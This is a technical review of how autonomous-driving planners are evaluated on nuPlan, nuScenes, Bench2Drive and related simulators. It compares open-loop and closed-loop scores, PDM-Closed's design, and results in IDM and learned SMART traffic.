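Predicting a human's trajectory differs from driving partly because small errors compound once the planner controls the car. Suppose each plan drifts to the right by 10 centimetres per second. In open loop, the harness returns the car to the human's path before every plan, so a three-second plan has an average error of only 17.5 centimetres, half of Ego-MLP's average error on nuScenes. In closed loop, if the planner doesn't correct the drift, the car is 1.5 metres off and partly in the next lane after 15 seconds, the length of a nuPlan test.

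A planner trained on human driving may be unable to recover after drifting off course, because humans rarely stray that far and the recordings contain few examples of recovery. Researchers call this mismatch between training and driving covariate shift. In a scene that Dauner and colleagues illustrate, PDM-Open is extrapolating its own errors after half a second of simulation, and it eventually leaves the road. The side-camera result in CARLA supports this explanation, since prediction error became much more informative about driving performance when the evaluation included views from off the expert's course.

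*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern with recent end-to-end planners. It compared the planners' results in simulations of different lengths with an open-loop score based on safety and comfort, not on L2. The correlation between the two fell sharply once the simulation lasted longer than the planners' planning horizon.

Open-loop scoring also penalizes safe plans that differ from the human's. Dauner and colleagues show a scene where IDM chooses a different lane from the human but stays on the road. IDM gets a high closed-loop score and a low open-loop score. If lanes are 3.5 metres wide, a plan one lane over from the human's path has an L2 error of 3.5 metres, ten times Ego-MLP's average.

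Lane choice probably isn't the main reason for IDM's open-loop score of 38. Under the nuPlan formula, eight seconds in a parallel lane would lower each of the two displacement sub-scores by 3.5/8 without affecting the heading sub-scores. The scenario would still score about 85, unless the deviation triggered the multiplier that sets the score to zero.

Differences in speed can lower the open-loop score much more. If IDM's plan accelerates 0.5 m/s² more than the human, it is 1 metre ahead after two seconds but 16 metres ahead after eight. This would explain why limiting IDM's acceleration to 0.1 m/s² raised its open-loop score by 10 points. The same limit lowered its CLS-R by 23 points, since a car that accelerates so gently makes little progress.

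The example also shows why the length of the plan matters. OLS compares eight seconds of trajectory, but nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds to steer and accelerate, and the planner submits newer plans before those two seconds are over. IDM's plan differs from the human's by 1 metre in the first two seconds and by up to 16 metres in the remaining six, which only OLS uses.

Dauner and colleagues propose limiting open-loop evaluation to a short horizon, such as two seconds. This would remove the mismatch with the controller, but it would also let blind planners score well, as they do on nuScenes. Over eight seconds, a planner needs more information about the scene, but it also has to predict which of several reasonable actions the human chose.

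Past motion causes a different kind of failure, because it predicts the human's next move but doesn't show the reason for it. If a planner in closed loop slows slightly by mistake, its past motion looks like that of a human braking for a reason, and it may brake further. Researchers call this causal confusion.

PDM-Open's results fit this account. Without the centerline, adding the ego history raised OLS from 69 to 72 but cut CLS-R from 51 to 38 and CLS-NR from 50 to 34. With the centerline, adding the history made little difference to any score, perhaps because the centerline is a better guide than the car's past motion. PlanCNN, which gets no ego status, had the best closed-loop scores of the learned planners, with a CLS-R of 72 and a CLS-NR of 73, but an OLS of only 64. Dauner and colleagues think that leaving out ego status may be the reason, but PlanCNN differs from the other planners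 in many ways.

A trajectory can also be close to the human's and still be hard to drive. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) points out that displacement error is calculated separately for each position, so it doesn't capture jumps between them. Suppose a plan has a position every half second, alternately 10 centimetres ahead of the human's and 10 centimetres behind. Its L2 error is 0.10 metres, which would be excellent on nuScenes. If the human holds a steady speed, following the plan exactly would mean switching between accelerating and braking at 1.6 m/s² every half second.

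### Correcting the part of the plan that the car never follows

Since nuPlan's controller ignores everything after two seconds, Dauner and colleagues could change the open-loop score without changing the driving. They took the trajectory from PDM-Closed and trained a small network to predict how far the human's positions would differ from it. The result, PDM-Hybrid, adds this correction only to positions later than a chosen time C, the correction horizon:

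hybrid(t) = closed(t) + correction(t) if t > C, and hybrid(t) = closed(t) otherwise.

| Planner | Where the correction applies | OLS | CLS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | nowhere | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | after 3 s | 72 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | after 2.5 s | 84 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | after 2 s | 84 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | from the start | 87 | 58 |
| PDM-Open | no PDM-Closed trajectory to correct | 86 | 54 |

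Correcting only the part of the planned trajectory beyond two seconds doubles the open-loop score (OLS), from 42 to 84, while the car makes the same manoeuvres. Correcting the first two seconds as well raises OLS by only 3 more points but lowers the closed-loop score with reactive traffic (CLS-R) by 34, and the hybrid then drives hardly better than PDM-Open.

With PDM-Hybrid, the open-loop score doubles while the driving stays the same, so the rise can't come from better driving. This is clearer evidence than a comparison of different planners, which vary in design, training and inputs at once.

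The 2023 nuPlan challenge ranked entrants by the mean of the open-loop score (OLS) and two closed-loop scores (CLS-NR and CLS-R), so open-loop prediction affected the ranking. On Dauner and colleagues' own test set, PDM-Closed averages 76 and PDM-Hybrid 90. An earlier version of the hybrid, with a different forecasting network, won the challenge with 90 points, and the runner-up had 87. The team's scores on its own test set and the challenge's were nearly identical, so PDM-Closed alone would almost certainly not have won.

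Whether the correction exploits the benchmark depends on what the open-loop score is meant to measure. The score rose because the planner got better at forecasting a human driver, which is a real gain if the score measures forecasting. But the challenge used the score to rank planners, and the correction did not improve the driving. The designers openly say they chose the correction because the challenge rewarded it. They also used the result to argue that good planning does not require accurate long-range forecasts.

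PDM-Closed needs to consider the future, even though it doesn't need to predict what a particular human would have done. It simulates its candidate trajectories four seconds ahead before choosing one, because the right move now can depend on what happens later. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a planner can ignore what happens after two seconds.

### Harder scenes and AD-MLP in closed loop

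The best defense of open-loop evaluation is that nuScenes is too easy. *DriveE2E* tests this with 800 traffic scenes recorded by roadside cameras at 15 intersections in Beijing and rebuilt in CARLA. The traffic does not react to the planner's car. *DriveE2E* trained five planners on half of the scenes and tested them on a quarter, in both open and closed loop. The L2 figures average the errors at one and two seconds.

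| Planner | L2 (m) | Success rate (%) | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.89 | 35.0 | 62.3 |
| MomAD | 0.98 | 29.6 | 61.0 |
| UniAD | 1.08 | 47.0 | 77.6 |
| TCP | 2.56 | 10.0 | 48.5 |
| AD-MLP | 8.36 | 1.0 | 29.0 |

AD-MLP, which had matched the best planners on nuScenes, has by far the largest error here and the lowest driving score of the five. A variant of TCP scores slightly lower, at 26.7, but has no L2 figure. The planners with large open-loop errors drove badly, but a smaller error did not always mean better driving. Among the three planners with errors around 1 metre, UniAD has the largest error, yet its driving score is more than 15 points higher than either of the others.

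AD-MLP's error after one second is 4.98 metres, which is too large to be explained by its lack of perception alone. A planner that just held its current velocity would be that far off only if the human was accelerating or braking at about 10 m/s², roughly the limit of what tyres allow. AD-MLP receives ego status, so it should do better than such a planner. Perhaps it learned little from 400 short training scenes, or its motion data were unreliable. In either case, perception accounts for only part of the gap between 8.36 metres and 1 metre.

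AD-MLP also does badly on Bench2Drive, in both open and closed loop. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that it solves none of the routes and has a driving score of only 18.05. *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) lists AD-MLP's scores by ability as 0% for merging, overtaking, emergency braking and giving way, and 4.35% for traffic signs.

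### Correlations measured since 2025

The strongest evidence in favour of open-loop evaluation comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) describes models of the same basic design with 900,000 to 118 million parameters. Waymo's researchers trained them to forecast traffic, fine-tuned them briefly to follow a route, and let them drive in 30-second simulations. As training compute increased, both prediction errors and the number of failed simulations fell. The researchers conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance, and suggest that earlier studies found otherwise because the planners they compared differed in many ways at once.

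The definition of failure weakens this conclusion somewhat. A simulation failed if the car caused a collision, made much more progress than the human had, or made much less. The last two conditions measure similarity to the human, which builds some of the agreement into the metric.

Prediction and driving can also improve together without better prediction causing better driving. Waymo's larger models were better at both, but when Dauner and colleagues gave PDM-Open the ego history without the centerline, prediction improved and driving got worse. So L2 may be reasonable for comparing sizes of one model but bad for choosing a model's inputs.

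Comparisons across designs remain discouraging. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for seven planners with both an L2 error and a driving score on Bench2Drive's routes. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, which is not statistically significant, although the figures in their table actually give −0.14. (A useful L2 would have a strongly negative correlation, since a lower error should mean a higher driving score.)

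Even the −0.14 correlation depends on one planner, TCP, which has the largest error and the lowest driving score. Without it, the correlation is +0.37, so among the other six, planners with larger errors tended to drive better. Seven planners are too few to settle the true correlation, but these results don't support ranking planners by L2. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners for NAVSIM's simulation-based score, which suggests that the choice of open-loop metric matters a great deal.

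*LaWanle* (2026) cites a larger comparison of 20 learned planners on 28 kinds of safety-critical events. The best planner handled 62% of the cases, and gains in open-loop score did not reliably improve closed-loop performance. These events are harder than everyday driving, so the result is weaker evidence about routine trips.

Closed-loop testing also causes some of the disagreement. Guan and colleagues note that closed-loop results depend on the controller, the simulator's physics and chance, which recordings may not reflect. Wang and colleagues report that the same planner's driving score on Bench2Drive varies by about 5 points between runs, so small differences in rank there mean little.

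The simulator's images can also cause problems for planners that use cameras. Zhao and colleagues found that planners got much worse when the images looked different from those in training, even in open loop, where the car's path stayed the same. They recovered much of the loss by adapting the planners' image features to the new simulator, and concluded that the mismatch between predicting a whole trajectory and driving with constant replanning was the larger problem. Image quality can't explain the results on nuPlan, because planners there get no images.

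## The rule-based planner that won the nuPlan challenge

PDM-Closed scores 92 out of 100 in nuPlan's reactive traffic without learning from recorded driving. It builds on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the same formula that controls the simulated cars around it. Whether the score reflects good driving depends on what IDM computes, what PDM-Closed adds to it, and how much of each suits only this simulator.

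### The Intelligent Driver Model

IDM sets a vehicle's acceleration with two equations:

dv/dt = a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (d/s)²)

d = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2·√(a·b))

Here v is the speed, s is the gap in metres, Δv is how fast the gap is closing, and d is the gap the vehicle should have. Engineers set the other symbols by hand. Dauner and colleagues use these values for their plain IDM planner and for PDM-Closed:

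| Symbol | Meaning | IDM | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | target speed | speed limit | 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the limit |
| a | maximum acceleration | 1.0 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| b | maximum deceleration | 3.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| T | time gap to the vehicle ahead | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| s₀ | minimum distance | 1 m | 1 m |
| δ | acceleration exponent | 4 | 10 |

On an empty road, the last term of the first equation is zero. The vehicle accelerates at almost *a* when it is slow, and less as it nears its target speed. Behind another vehicle, the last term depends on the ratio of the desired gap to the actual gap. The desired gap is one metre, plus the distance the vehicle covers in 1.5 seconds, plus an allowance that grows with the closing speed. If the two gaps are equal, the last term is 1 and the vehicle does not accelerate. If the actual gap is shorter, the vehicle brakes.

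In the earlier scene, the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and a car 25 metres ahead is travelling at 5 m/s. If the speed limit is 15 m/s, the desired gap is 1 + 15 + 10·5/(2√3), or 30.4 metres, so the last term is (30.4/25)² = 1.48. The speed term is (10/15)⁴ = 0.20. The acceleration is 1 × (1 − 0.20 − 1.48) = −0.68 m/s². IDM brakes gently at once, whereas the human held speed for two seconds and then braked three times as hard. Once it has slowed to 5 m/s, IDM settles about 8.6 metres behind the other car, almost exactly where the human ended up.

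The formula controls only speed. For steering, the plain IDM planner searches the map for a sequence of lanes towards the goal and follows their centerlines. It treats an intersection with a red light as a stationary obstacle.

### How PDM-Closed chooses a trajectory

PDM-Closed also starts with the map, where it finds the shortest sequence of lanes along its route and takes their centerline as its path. It then forecasts the positions of other road users by assuming that each keeps its current speed and heading. To limit the computation, it considers only the nearest 50 vehicles, 25 pedestrians, 10 bicycles and 50 static objects.

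Next it generates 15 proposals. Dauner and colleagues had found that no single target speed worked for IDM, because a high one made it aggressive in some scenes and a low one made it too slow in others. PDM-Closed therefore runs IDM with five target speeds along each of three paths: the centerline and lines one metre to its left and right. In the scene above, the proposal that targets the full speed limit initially brakes at 0.38 m/s², and the one that targets 80% of the limit at 0.60 m/s².

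PDM-Closed simulates each four-second proposal with a faster copy of nuPlan's own controller and vehicle model. *Predictive Driver Model*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues' technical report on the challenge entry, explains that nuPlan's controller often fails to follow a planned trajectory closely. PDM-Closed therefore evaluates where the car would end up, which may differ from the plan.

PDM-Closed's scoring function closely follows nuPlan's closed-loop score and keeps its weights of 5 for time to collision, 5 for progress and 2 for comfort. Suppose one safe proposal makes the most progress but brakes too hard for comfort, while another safe proposal makes 80% as much progress smoothly. The first scores (5 + 5 + 0)/12 = 0.83 and the second (5 + 4 + 2)/12 = 0.92, so PDM-Closed selects the second.

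When PDM-Closed scores its proposals, it leaves out two parts of nuPlan's score. It doesn't check the speed limit, because IDM's target speed never exceeds it. It also can't check whether a proposal makes at least 20% of the human driver's progress, because it has no access to the human's trajectory. It measures progress against the best of its own safe proposals instead.

PDM-Closed then extends the best proposal to eight seconds with IDM and submits it. If it predicts a collision within two seconds even on this trajectory, it brakes instead. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), which builds PDM-Closed into a larger planner, reports that this emergency brake works only below 5 m/s and decelerates at 4.05 m/s², nuPlan's comfort limit. The whole cycle takes 91 milliseconds, well within the time nuPlan allows.

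### Results on 1,118 scenarios and in the 2023 challenge

Dauner and colleagues tested on 1,118 scenarios, up to 100 for each of the 14 scenario types in the challenge. Researchers now call this set Val14.

| Planner | Type | CLS-R | CLS-NR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92 | 93 |
| IDM | rules | 77 | 76 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 72 | 73 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 55 | 59 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 50 | 53 |
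| Log replay | the recorded human drive | 80 | 94 |

Even plain IDM beat the best learned planner, and PDM-Closed scored at least 15 points higher than IDM. Dauner and colleagues removed parts of PDM-Closed to see where that gain came from. CLS-R fell from 92 to 89 without the sideways offsets, to 88 without the range of target speeds, and to 86 without the forecasts, so none of these parts alone explains the gain. The researchers didn't try a different scoring function, although that is the part most open to suspicion.

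Dauner and colleagues also give the sub-scores of PDM-Hybrid, which drives the same way as PDM-Closed. It caused a collision in about 2% of the scenarios and kept to the speed limit in essentially all of them. It lost the most on progress, where it scored 90 to 92. They point out that the human drivers often exceeded the speed limit, so a planner that obeys it can't always match the drivers' progress.

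An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 challenge. Dauner and colleagues count 25 participating teams, while Motional, the company behind nuPlan, says in its announcement, *International Teams Advance AV Research in 2023 nuPlan Challenge* (2023), that fifty responded. The last two rows are baselines that the organisers ran.

| Entry | CLS-R | CLS-NR | OLS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid, early version | 93 | 93 | 83 | 90 |
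| hoplan | 89 | 88 | 85 | 87 |
| pegasus_multi_path | 82 | 85 | 88 | 85 |
| Urban Driver | 68 | 70 | 86 | 75 |
| IDM | 72 | 75 | 29 | 59 |

The winner had the lowest open-loop score of the top three but won on its closed-loop driving. The other two teams, hoplan and pegasus_multi_path, relied more on learning. Both trained networks to imitate human drivers, but hoplan passed its network's output through an optimiser to avoid collisions, and pegasus_multi_path used a collision detector to trigger replanning. Karnchanachari and colleagues, who built nuPlan, concluded that learned planners needed such post-processing to drive in closed loop.

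The winning entry also detected whether a test was open-loop or closed-loop. It simulated its previous trajectory one step ahead and compared the result with the ego vehicle's actual position. If the two clearly differed, the car was following the human recording, so the test was open-loop and the entry skipped its rule-based part. Dauner and colleagues say they did this to save computing time, and they dropped it once they had a faster network. It probably gained few points or none, since on their own test set the learned part alone and the combined planner both had an OLS of 84. But it means the entry's open-loop and closed-loop scores came from different planners.

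### The same formula in the planner and the traffic

A sceptic could argue that PDM-Closed is good at nuPlan rather than at driving. The cars around it follow the same formula it does, it chooses trajectories by nearly the same criteria the benchmark uses to score them, and it outscores the recorded human driver.

Karnchanachari and colleagues raised the first objection themselves, about their plain IDM baseline. Reactive vehicles in nuPlan stay on the centerline of their lane, never cut in, and slow down smoothly behind whatever is ahead. A planner designed for orderly traffic will therefore rarely encounter anything else. Dauner and colleagues also call this traffic unrealistically passive.

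In non-reactive traffic, where IDM doesn't control the other vehicles, PDM-Closed scores 93, one point more than in reactive traffic, and the IDM planner scores 76, one point less. Using the same formula as the simulated traffic therefore can't account for most of their lead over the learned planners of 2023.

The nuPlan team's own baselines show the same pattern. Their IDM planner scored 73 in non-reactive traffic and 76 in reactive traffic, while their two learned planners each scored one point lower in reactive traffic. But the baseline that holds its speed in a straight line gained five points, even though it shares nothing with IDM. Cars that brake for the ego vehicle seem to help simple planners in general.

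PDM-Closed also doesn't take full advantage of the match. It predicts that other cars will hold a constant speed, which is wrong whenever a car brakes or pulls away. Predicting them with IDM would give it an almost exact model of reactive traffic.

Newer results make the objection harder to dismiss. Diffusion Planner, a network that imitates human drivers, scores 89.9 in non-reactive traffic but only 82.8 in reactive traffic, so PDM-Closed's lead over it grows from 3 points to more than 9. Reactive traffic may favour planners built on IDM, or it may be hard for imitation learners because they trained on human-driven traffic.

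Results from two other learned planners support the second explanation. CaRL was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in simulation. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scores 93.9 in non-reactive traffic and 93.1 in reactive traffic. CaRL had trained in both kinds of traffic, so it may have adapted to IDM through training rather than design. But GIGAFLOW, which was trained by driving among copies of itself and without nuPlan data, scores 93.8 in reactive traffic, according to Le Large and colleagues. A planner can evidently do well in reactive traffic without containing IDM or training against it.

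None of this measures how much IDM traffic helps PDM-Closed, because replayed traffic is also unrealistic. Dauner and colleagues consider it too aggressive. A proper test needs traffic that reacts but doesn't follow IDM, such as simulated drivers trained on recordings.

### Searching by the benchmark's own criteria

PDM-Closed generates 15 candidate trajectories, scores each by roughly the benchmark's rules and selects the best. This directly optimises for the test, which is also what a planner should do if the test measures the right things, and avoiding collisions and staying on the road are clearly among them. A planner that scores higher because it crashes less has improved at driving, regardless of how it chooses its trajectories.

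The objection is stronger where nuPlan's criteria differ from those of a good driver. PDM-Closed copies nuPlan's rule that being hit from behind carries no penalty, so, unlike a careful driver, it does not account for the risk of being hit when it brakes hard in front of a car that is following closely.

Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, offers the best comparison for judging how much PDM-Closed's score depends on closely copying the metric. Look implemented sixteen planners from standard textbook methods, each with its own cost function. The best on nuPlan, a lattice planner, samples curves along the route with various sideways offsets and speeds, and picks the lowest-cost one that avoids a collision. On Val14 it scores 90.4 in reactive traffic and 90.0 in non-reactive traffic, about two and three points below PDM-Closed, respectively. So a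 hand-written planner can achieve most of PDM-Closed's score without copying the metric.

But Look tuned the lattice planner's weights on 84 training scenarios against nuPlan's non-reactive score, so the benchmark still had some influence. The two planners also generate trajectories differently, so the gap may have nothing to do with scoring. A smaller result from Le Large and colleagues suggests that the exact weights hardly matter. Their planner chooses between one trajectory from PDM-Closed and one from a learned planner, using a score modelled on nuPlan's. Halving or doubling the score's weights for progress and time to collision changed CLS-R by at most 0.33 points. However, their planner has only two trajectories to choose from, so the weights can affect its choice less than they can in PDM-Closed.

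PDM-Closed has another advantage that no real car has, an exact copy of the controller and vehicle model that will carry out its plan. Canevaro and colleagues made this copy inexact by adding random errors to the acceleration and steering commands. The table gives CLS-NR on Val14 without errors and with the strongest slowly drifting errors they tested.

| Planner | Type | No errors | Strong errors |
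|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 87.1 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.8 | 70.5 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 89.9 | 52.9 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 84.3 | 42.7 |

PDM-Closed loses 22 points, so it depends on the car behaving as predicted. The two imitation learners, which don't simulate the controller, lose about 37 and 42 points. PDM-Closed's lead over them therefore grows, whereas it would be expected to shrink if it came from knowing the controller exactly.

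### Outscoring the human recording

PDM-Closed beats the recorded human only in reactive traffic, by 92 to 80. In non-reactive traffic it scores 93 and the human recording 94.

The recorded human drive's score of 80 is weak evidence of how well humans drive, because a replayed trajectory can't respond when the other cars depart from the original scene. Canevaro and colleagues kept only scenarios in which the replayed human drive caused no collision when the other traffic was replayed too. When the other vehicles followed IDM instead, the same replayed drives caused collisions in 22% of the scenarios.

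Controller drift accounts for some of the remaining losses. In non-reactive traffic, the recorded human gets 98 out of 100 for staying on the drivable area. Professional drivers are unlikely to have left the road in 2% of the scenes, so the controller or the map probably caused the loss. PDM-Closed can correct for drift because it simulates the controller before choosing a trajectory, which isn't possible when replaying a recorded drive. The human also gets 97 for keeping to the speed limit, where PDM-Hybrid gets 100, but that difference reflects how the human drove.

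A score above the human recording therefore mostly shows that the recording is a poor benchmark for drivers once the traffic starts to react. It is not evidence of superhuman driving or a sign of cheating.

### What PDM-Closed cannot do

PDM-Closed doesn't change lanes. Dauner and colleagues explain that attempted lane changes often ended in a collision while the car was between lanes, which nuPlan penalises heavily. The planner can move a metre to either side of the centerline, but it can't pull around a car that blocks its lane.

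Val14 barely penalises this. The set includes 70 "changing lane" scenarios. In Le Large and colleagues' tests, PDM-Closed (with a stricter emergency brake) scores 94.3 on them in reactive traffic, above its average of 92.4. FlowDrive, a learned planner with rule-based post-processing, scores 91.3. A planner can evidently follow its own lane for 15 seconds, make about as much progress as the human and score close to the maximum, even in scenarios labelled as lane changes.

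This limitation shows up in interPlan, a harder test that adds obstacles, dense traffic and jaywalking pedestrians to nuPlan scenes. Le Large and colleagues report that PDM-Closed scores 9 out of 100 at overtaking parked vehicles, 18 at construction zones and zero at avoiding crashed cars.

A rule-based planner need not have these limits. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAD, a rule-based planner that removes several of PDM-Closed's restrictions. RAD searches for new possible paths at every step, instead of fixing them at the start of a scenario as PDM-Closed does. It also considers neighbouring lanes, including those for oncoming traffic, and relaxes its rules about them when something blocks the way. It scores 72 on interPlan, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed. RAD uses a set of typical trajectories drawn from human driving data, but no neural network.

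*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) switches from PDM-Closed to a learned policy whenever all 15 of PDM-Closed's proposals score zero. The paper describes PDM-Closed as overly conservative because it can't change lanes.

The planner also performs poorly in unfamiliar places. Canevaro and colleagues converted drone recordings from four German cities and San Francisco into 1,182 nuPlan scenarios, with many more pedestrians and cyclists than usual. In non-reactive traffic, PDM-Closed's score fell from 92.8 on Val14 to 48.1 on these scenarios. CaRL's score fell to 72.6, and three planners that learned at least partly by imitation scored between 34 and 37.

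PDM-Closed failed there because it made too little progress. On average it covered only half of the human's distance, and in a third of the scenarios it covered less than 20%, which scores zero. The planner uses a copy of the metric to choose among 15 proposals, but that doesn't help if none of them gets past the obstacle. It avoided at-fault collisions in 89% of the scenarios, tied with CaRL for the highest share among the five planners.

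Canevaro and colleagues had relaxed several of nuPlan's thresholds for these scenarios, for example by letting the car stray three metres off the mapped road instead of 30 centimetres. If PDM-Closed kept its original thresholds, it would have rejected manoeuvres the test permitted, which may explain some of its low progress.

Finally, PDM-Closed needs a detailed map and the true positions of everything around it. Look's experiments suggest that rule-based planning doesn't depend entirely on such perfect information. In HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images, Look gave the sixteen textbook planners UniAD's perception output and no detailed map. Nine scored higher than UniAD's own learned planner, and the best scored 41.8 to UniAD's 32.0. However, the experiment didn't include PDM-Closed and covered only one perception system.

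The evidence doesn't support calling PDM-Closed an exploit. It outscores IDM because it chooses better among possible manoeuvres, which is a driving skill. Some of its lead in reactive traffic may come from the shared formula. The bigger problem is that Val14 mostly tests following a lane safely, so a score of 92 is weak evidence of how well a planner handles other kinds of driving.

### nuPlan standings in 2026

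Purely rule-based planners no longer have the highest scores on Val14. The table lists published scores by planner type, with the date of the paper reporting each one.

| Planner | Type | CLS-NR | CLS-R | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | learned and rules | 95.6 | 94.2 | April 2026 |
| FlowDrive with post-processing | learned and rules | 94.8 | 93.0 | April 2026 |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 93.1 | July 2026 |
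| GIGAFLOW | reinforcement learning | – | 93.8 | April 2026 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | April 2026 |
| FlowDrive | imitation | 91.2 | 85.4 | April 2026 |
| Flow Planner | imitation | 90.4 | 83.3 | June 2026 |
| Lattice planner | rules | 90.0 | 90.4 | November 2026 |
| GRID-Planner | imitation, then reinforcement learning | 89.9 | 82.6 | October 2026 |

Le Large and colleagues built Mosaic, the best of these, from PDM-Closed and FlowDrive. At every step it discards any trajectory it predicts will cause a collision within two seconds, scores the rest and follows the best one. It caused 16 collisions in the 1,118 scenarios, while PDM-Closed and FlowDrive caused 25 each. The drop came from Mosaic's stricter collision check and harder emergency brake, because each planner alone caused 17 or fewer with those added. Combining the planners mainly raised the overall score.

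Among learned planners without any rules, only those trained by reinforcement learning have caught up with PDM-Closed. CaRL's exact place is uncertain, since Look cites scores of 91.3 and 90.6 for it, which would put it below PDM-Closed. Imitation learners come close in non-reactive traffic but remain 7 to 10 points behind in reactive traffic. Their scores also vary between papers. The table's Flow Planner figures come from *G2DP* (2026), but *GRID-Planner* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.2 and 79.9 from running Flow Planner's published code.

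Planners can rank differently when their scores are averaged over several test sets. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports that its learned planner averages 85.6 over six nuPlan settings, ahead of PDM-Closed at 84.5. But on Val14 in reactive traffic, its reported margins imply a score of about 87 for the learned planner, five points behind PDM-Closed. PDM-Closed's average is low mainly because of Test14-hard, where it scores 65.1 in non-reactive traffic and 75.2 in reactive traffic. Researchers built that set from scenarios that PDM-Closed handles badly, so it isn't a fair test of PDM-Closed against other planners.

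Test14-hard is more informative about rule-based planners other than PDM-Closed. In reactive traffic, RAD scores 80.5, Look's lattice planner 79.3, and GRID-Planner 71.2. The best combined planner in Look's comparison, Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement, scores 82.0.

The top scores on Val14 are now close enough for flaws in the benchmark to matter. Le Large and colleagues examined Mosaic's 16 remaining collisions and judged that no planner could have avoided ten of them. Five of those scenarios start with the car already in a collision or about to have one, and the recordings for the other five contain objects that flicker or were never there. The ten scenarios are worth 0.9 points, more than twice the gap between Mosaic and GIGAFLOW in reactive traffic.

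## Whether the rule-based lead survives different traffic

If PDM-Closed leads partly because it uses the same formula as the simulated cars, its lead should shrink when those cars drive by a different method. In late 2025, two groups replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with models that learned from recorded traffic and react to the ego vehicle, and their results partly conflict.

### From IDM to learned traffic

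Suppose an IDM car is travelling at 10 m/s in an empty lane with a speed limit of 15 m/s, and the ego vehicle, slightly ahead in the next lane at 8 m/s, needs to move into that lane. IDM responds only to what is ahead in its own lane, so the car accelerates at 0.8 m/s² and closes the gap. If the ego vehicle moves in 6 metres ahead of it, the formula gives a braking rate of 12.4 m/s² (with the parameter values given earlier for the IDM planner), which is more than tyres allow. A human driver would probably have slowed down sooner, or sped up to keep the ego vehicle out.

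IDM traffic is passive, which usually makes driving easier but can also lower a planner's score. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) examines the 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In eight of them, an IDM car did something unsafe, such as running a red light. In four more, PDM-Closed collided while merging, because IDM cars don't react to traffic in a neighbouring lane even when that lane is about to join theirs.

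Replayed traffic has the opposite bias. Replayed cars never yield, so when the planner departs from what the human driver did, they behave like very aggressive drivers.

*SMART* (2024) introduced a traffic model that works much like a language model but predicts short movements instead of words. The version built for nuPlan has a vocabulary of 1,024 movements, each half a second long. Every half second, it takes in the map and the last second of motion and picks the most probable next movement for each car. The input includes the ego vehicle's actual position and recent motion, so a SMART car can yield to a merging vehicle or not, depending on what drivers in the recordings tended to do.

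### The standings in SMART traffic

In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) trained SMART on 150,000 nuPlan scenarios and used it instead of IDM to simulate the traffic. They evaluated 13 planners, using each one's released weights, and the replayed human drive. The scoring formula stayed the same, so only the traffic differs between the columns below.

| Entry | Type | Val14, IDM | Val14, SMART | Test14-hard, IDM | Test14-hard, SMART |
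|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 93 | 90 | 85 | 82 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 93 | 89 | 76 | 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid | learned and rules | 93 | 89 | 76 | 72 |
| PLUTO | learned and rules | 87 | 84 | 76 | 69 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 83 | 78 | 68 | 63 |
| GameFormer | learned and rules | 82 | 78 | 70 | 62 |
| IDM | rules | 77 | 77 | 62 | 55 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 77 | 72 | 59 | 58 |
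| PlanCNN | imitation | 70 | 65 | 58 | 51 |
| DTPP | learned and rules | 64 | 62 | 47 | 47 |
| GC-PGP | imitation | 56 | 50 | 43 | 41 |
| PDM-Open | imitation | 55 | 53 | 37 | 38 |
| Urban Driver | imitation | 51 | 43 | 41 | 38 |
| Log replay | the recorded human drive | 80 | 76 | 69 | 64 |

Nearly all scores were lower in SMART traffic than in IDM traffic. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic overestimates planners and distorts their ranking. The table supports the first claim much better than the second, since the rank correlation between the 13 planners' IDM and SMART scores is 0.99 on Val14 and 0.98 on Test14-hard. With SMART traffic, PDM-Closed's lead over Diffusion Planner grew from 10 points to 11 on Val14 and from 8 to 11 on Test14-hard. CaRL tied PDM-Closed on Val14 in IDM traffic and led it by one point in SMART traffic. On Test14-hard, CaRL was already nine points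 ahead in IDM traffic.

They also report that imitation learners lose more points in simple scenarios and rule-based planners lose more in hard ones. Imitation learners lost an average of 5.2 points on Val14 and 2.8 on Test14-hard, while rule-based planners lost 2.0 and 4.5. But the rule-based averages cover only two planners, and the larger loss on Test14-hard comes from the plain IDM planner, which lost nothing on Val14 and seven points on Test14-hard. The other, PDM-Closed, lost four points on Val14 and two on Test14-hard.

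The finding that closed-loop training gives the best and most stable driving is based only on CaRL. CaRL has the highest score in both SMART columns. Its three-point losses are small, but a few lower-scoring planners lost less, as did PDM-Closed on Test14-hard.

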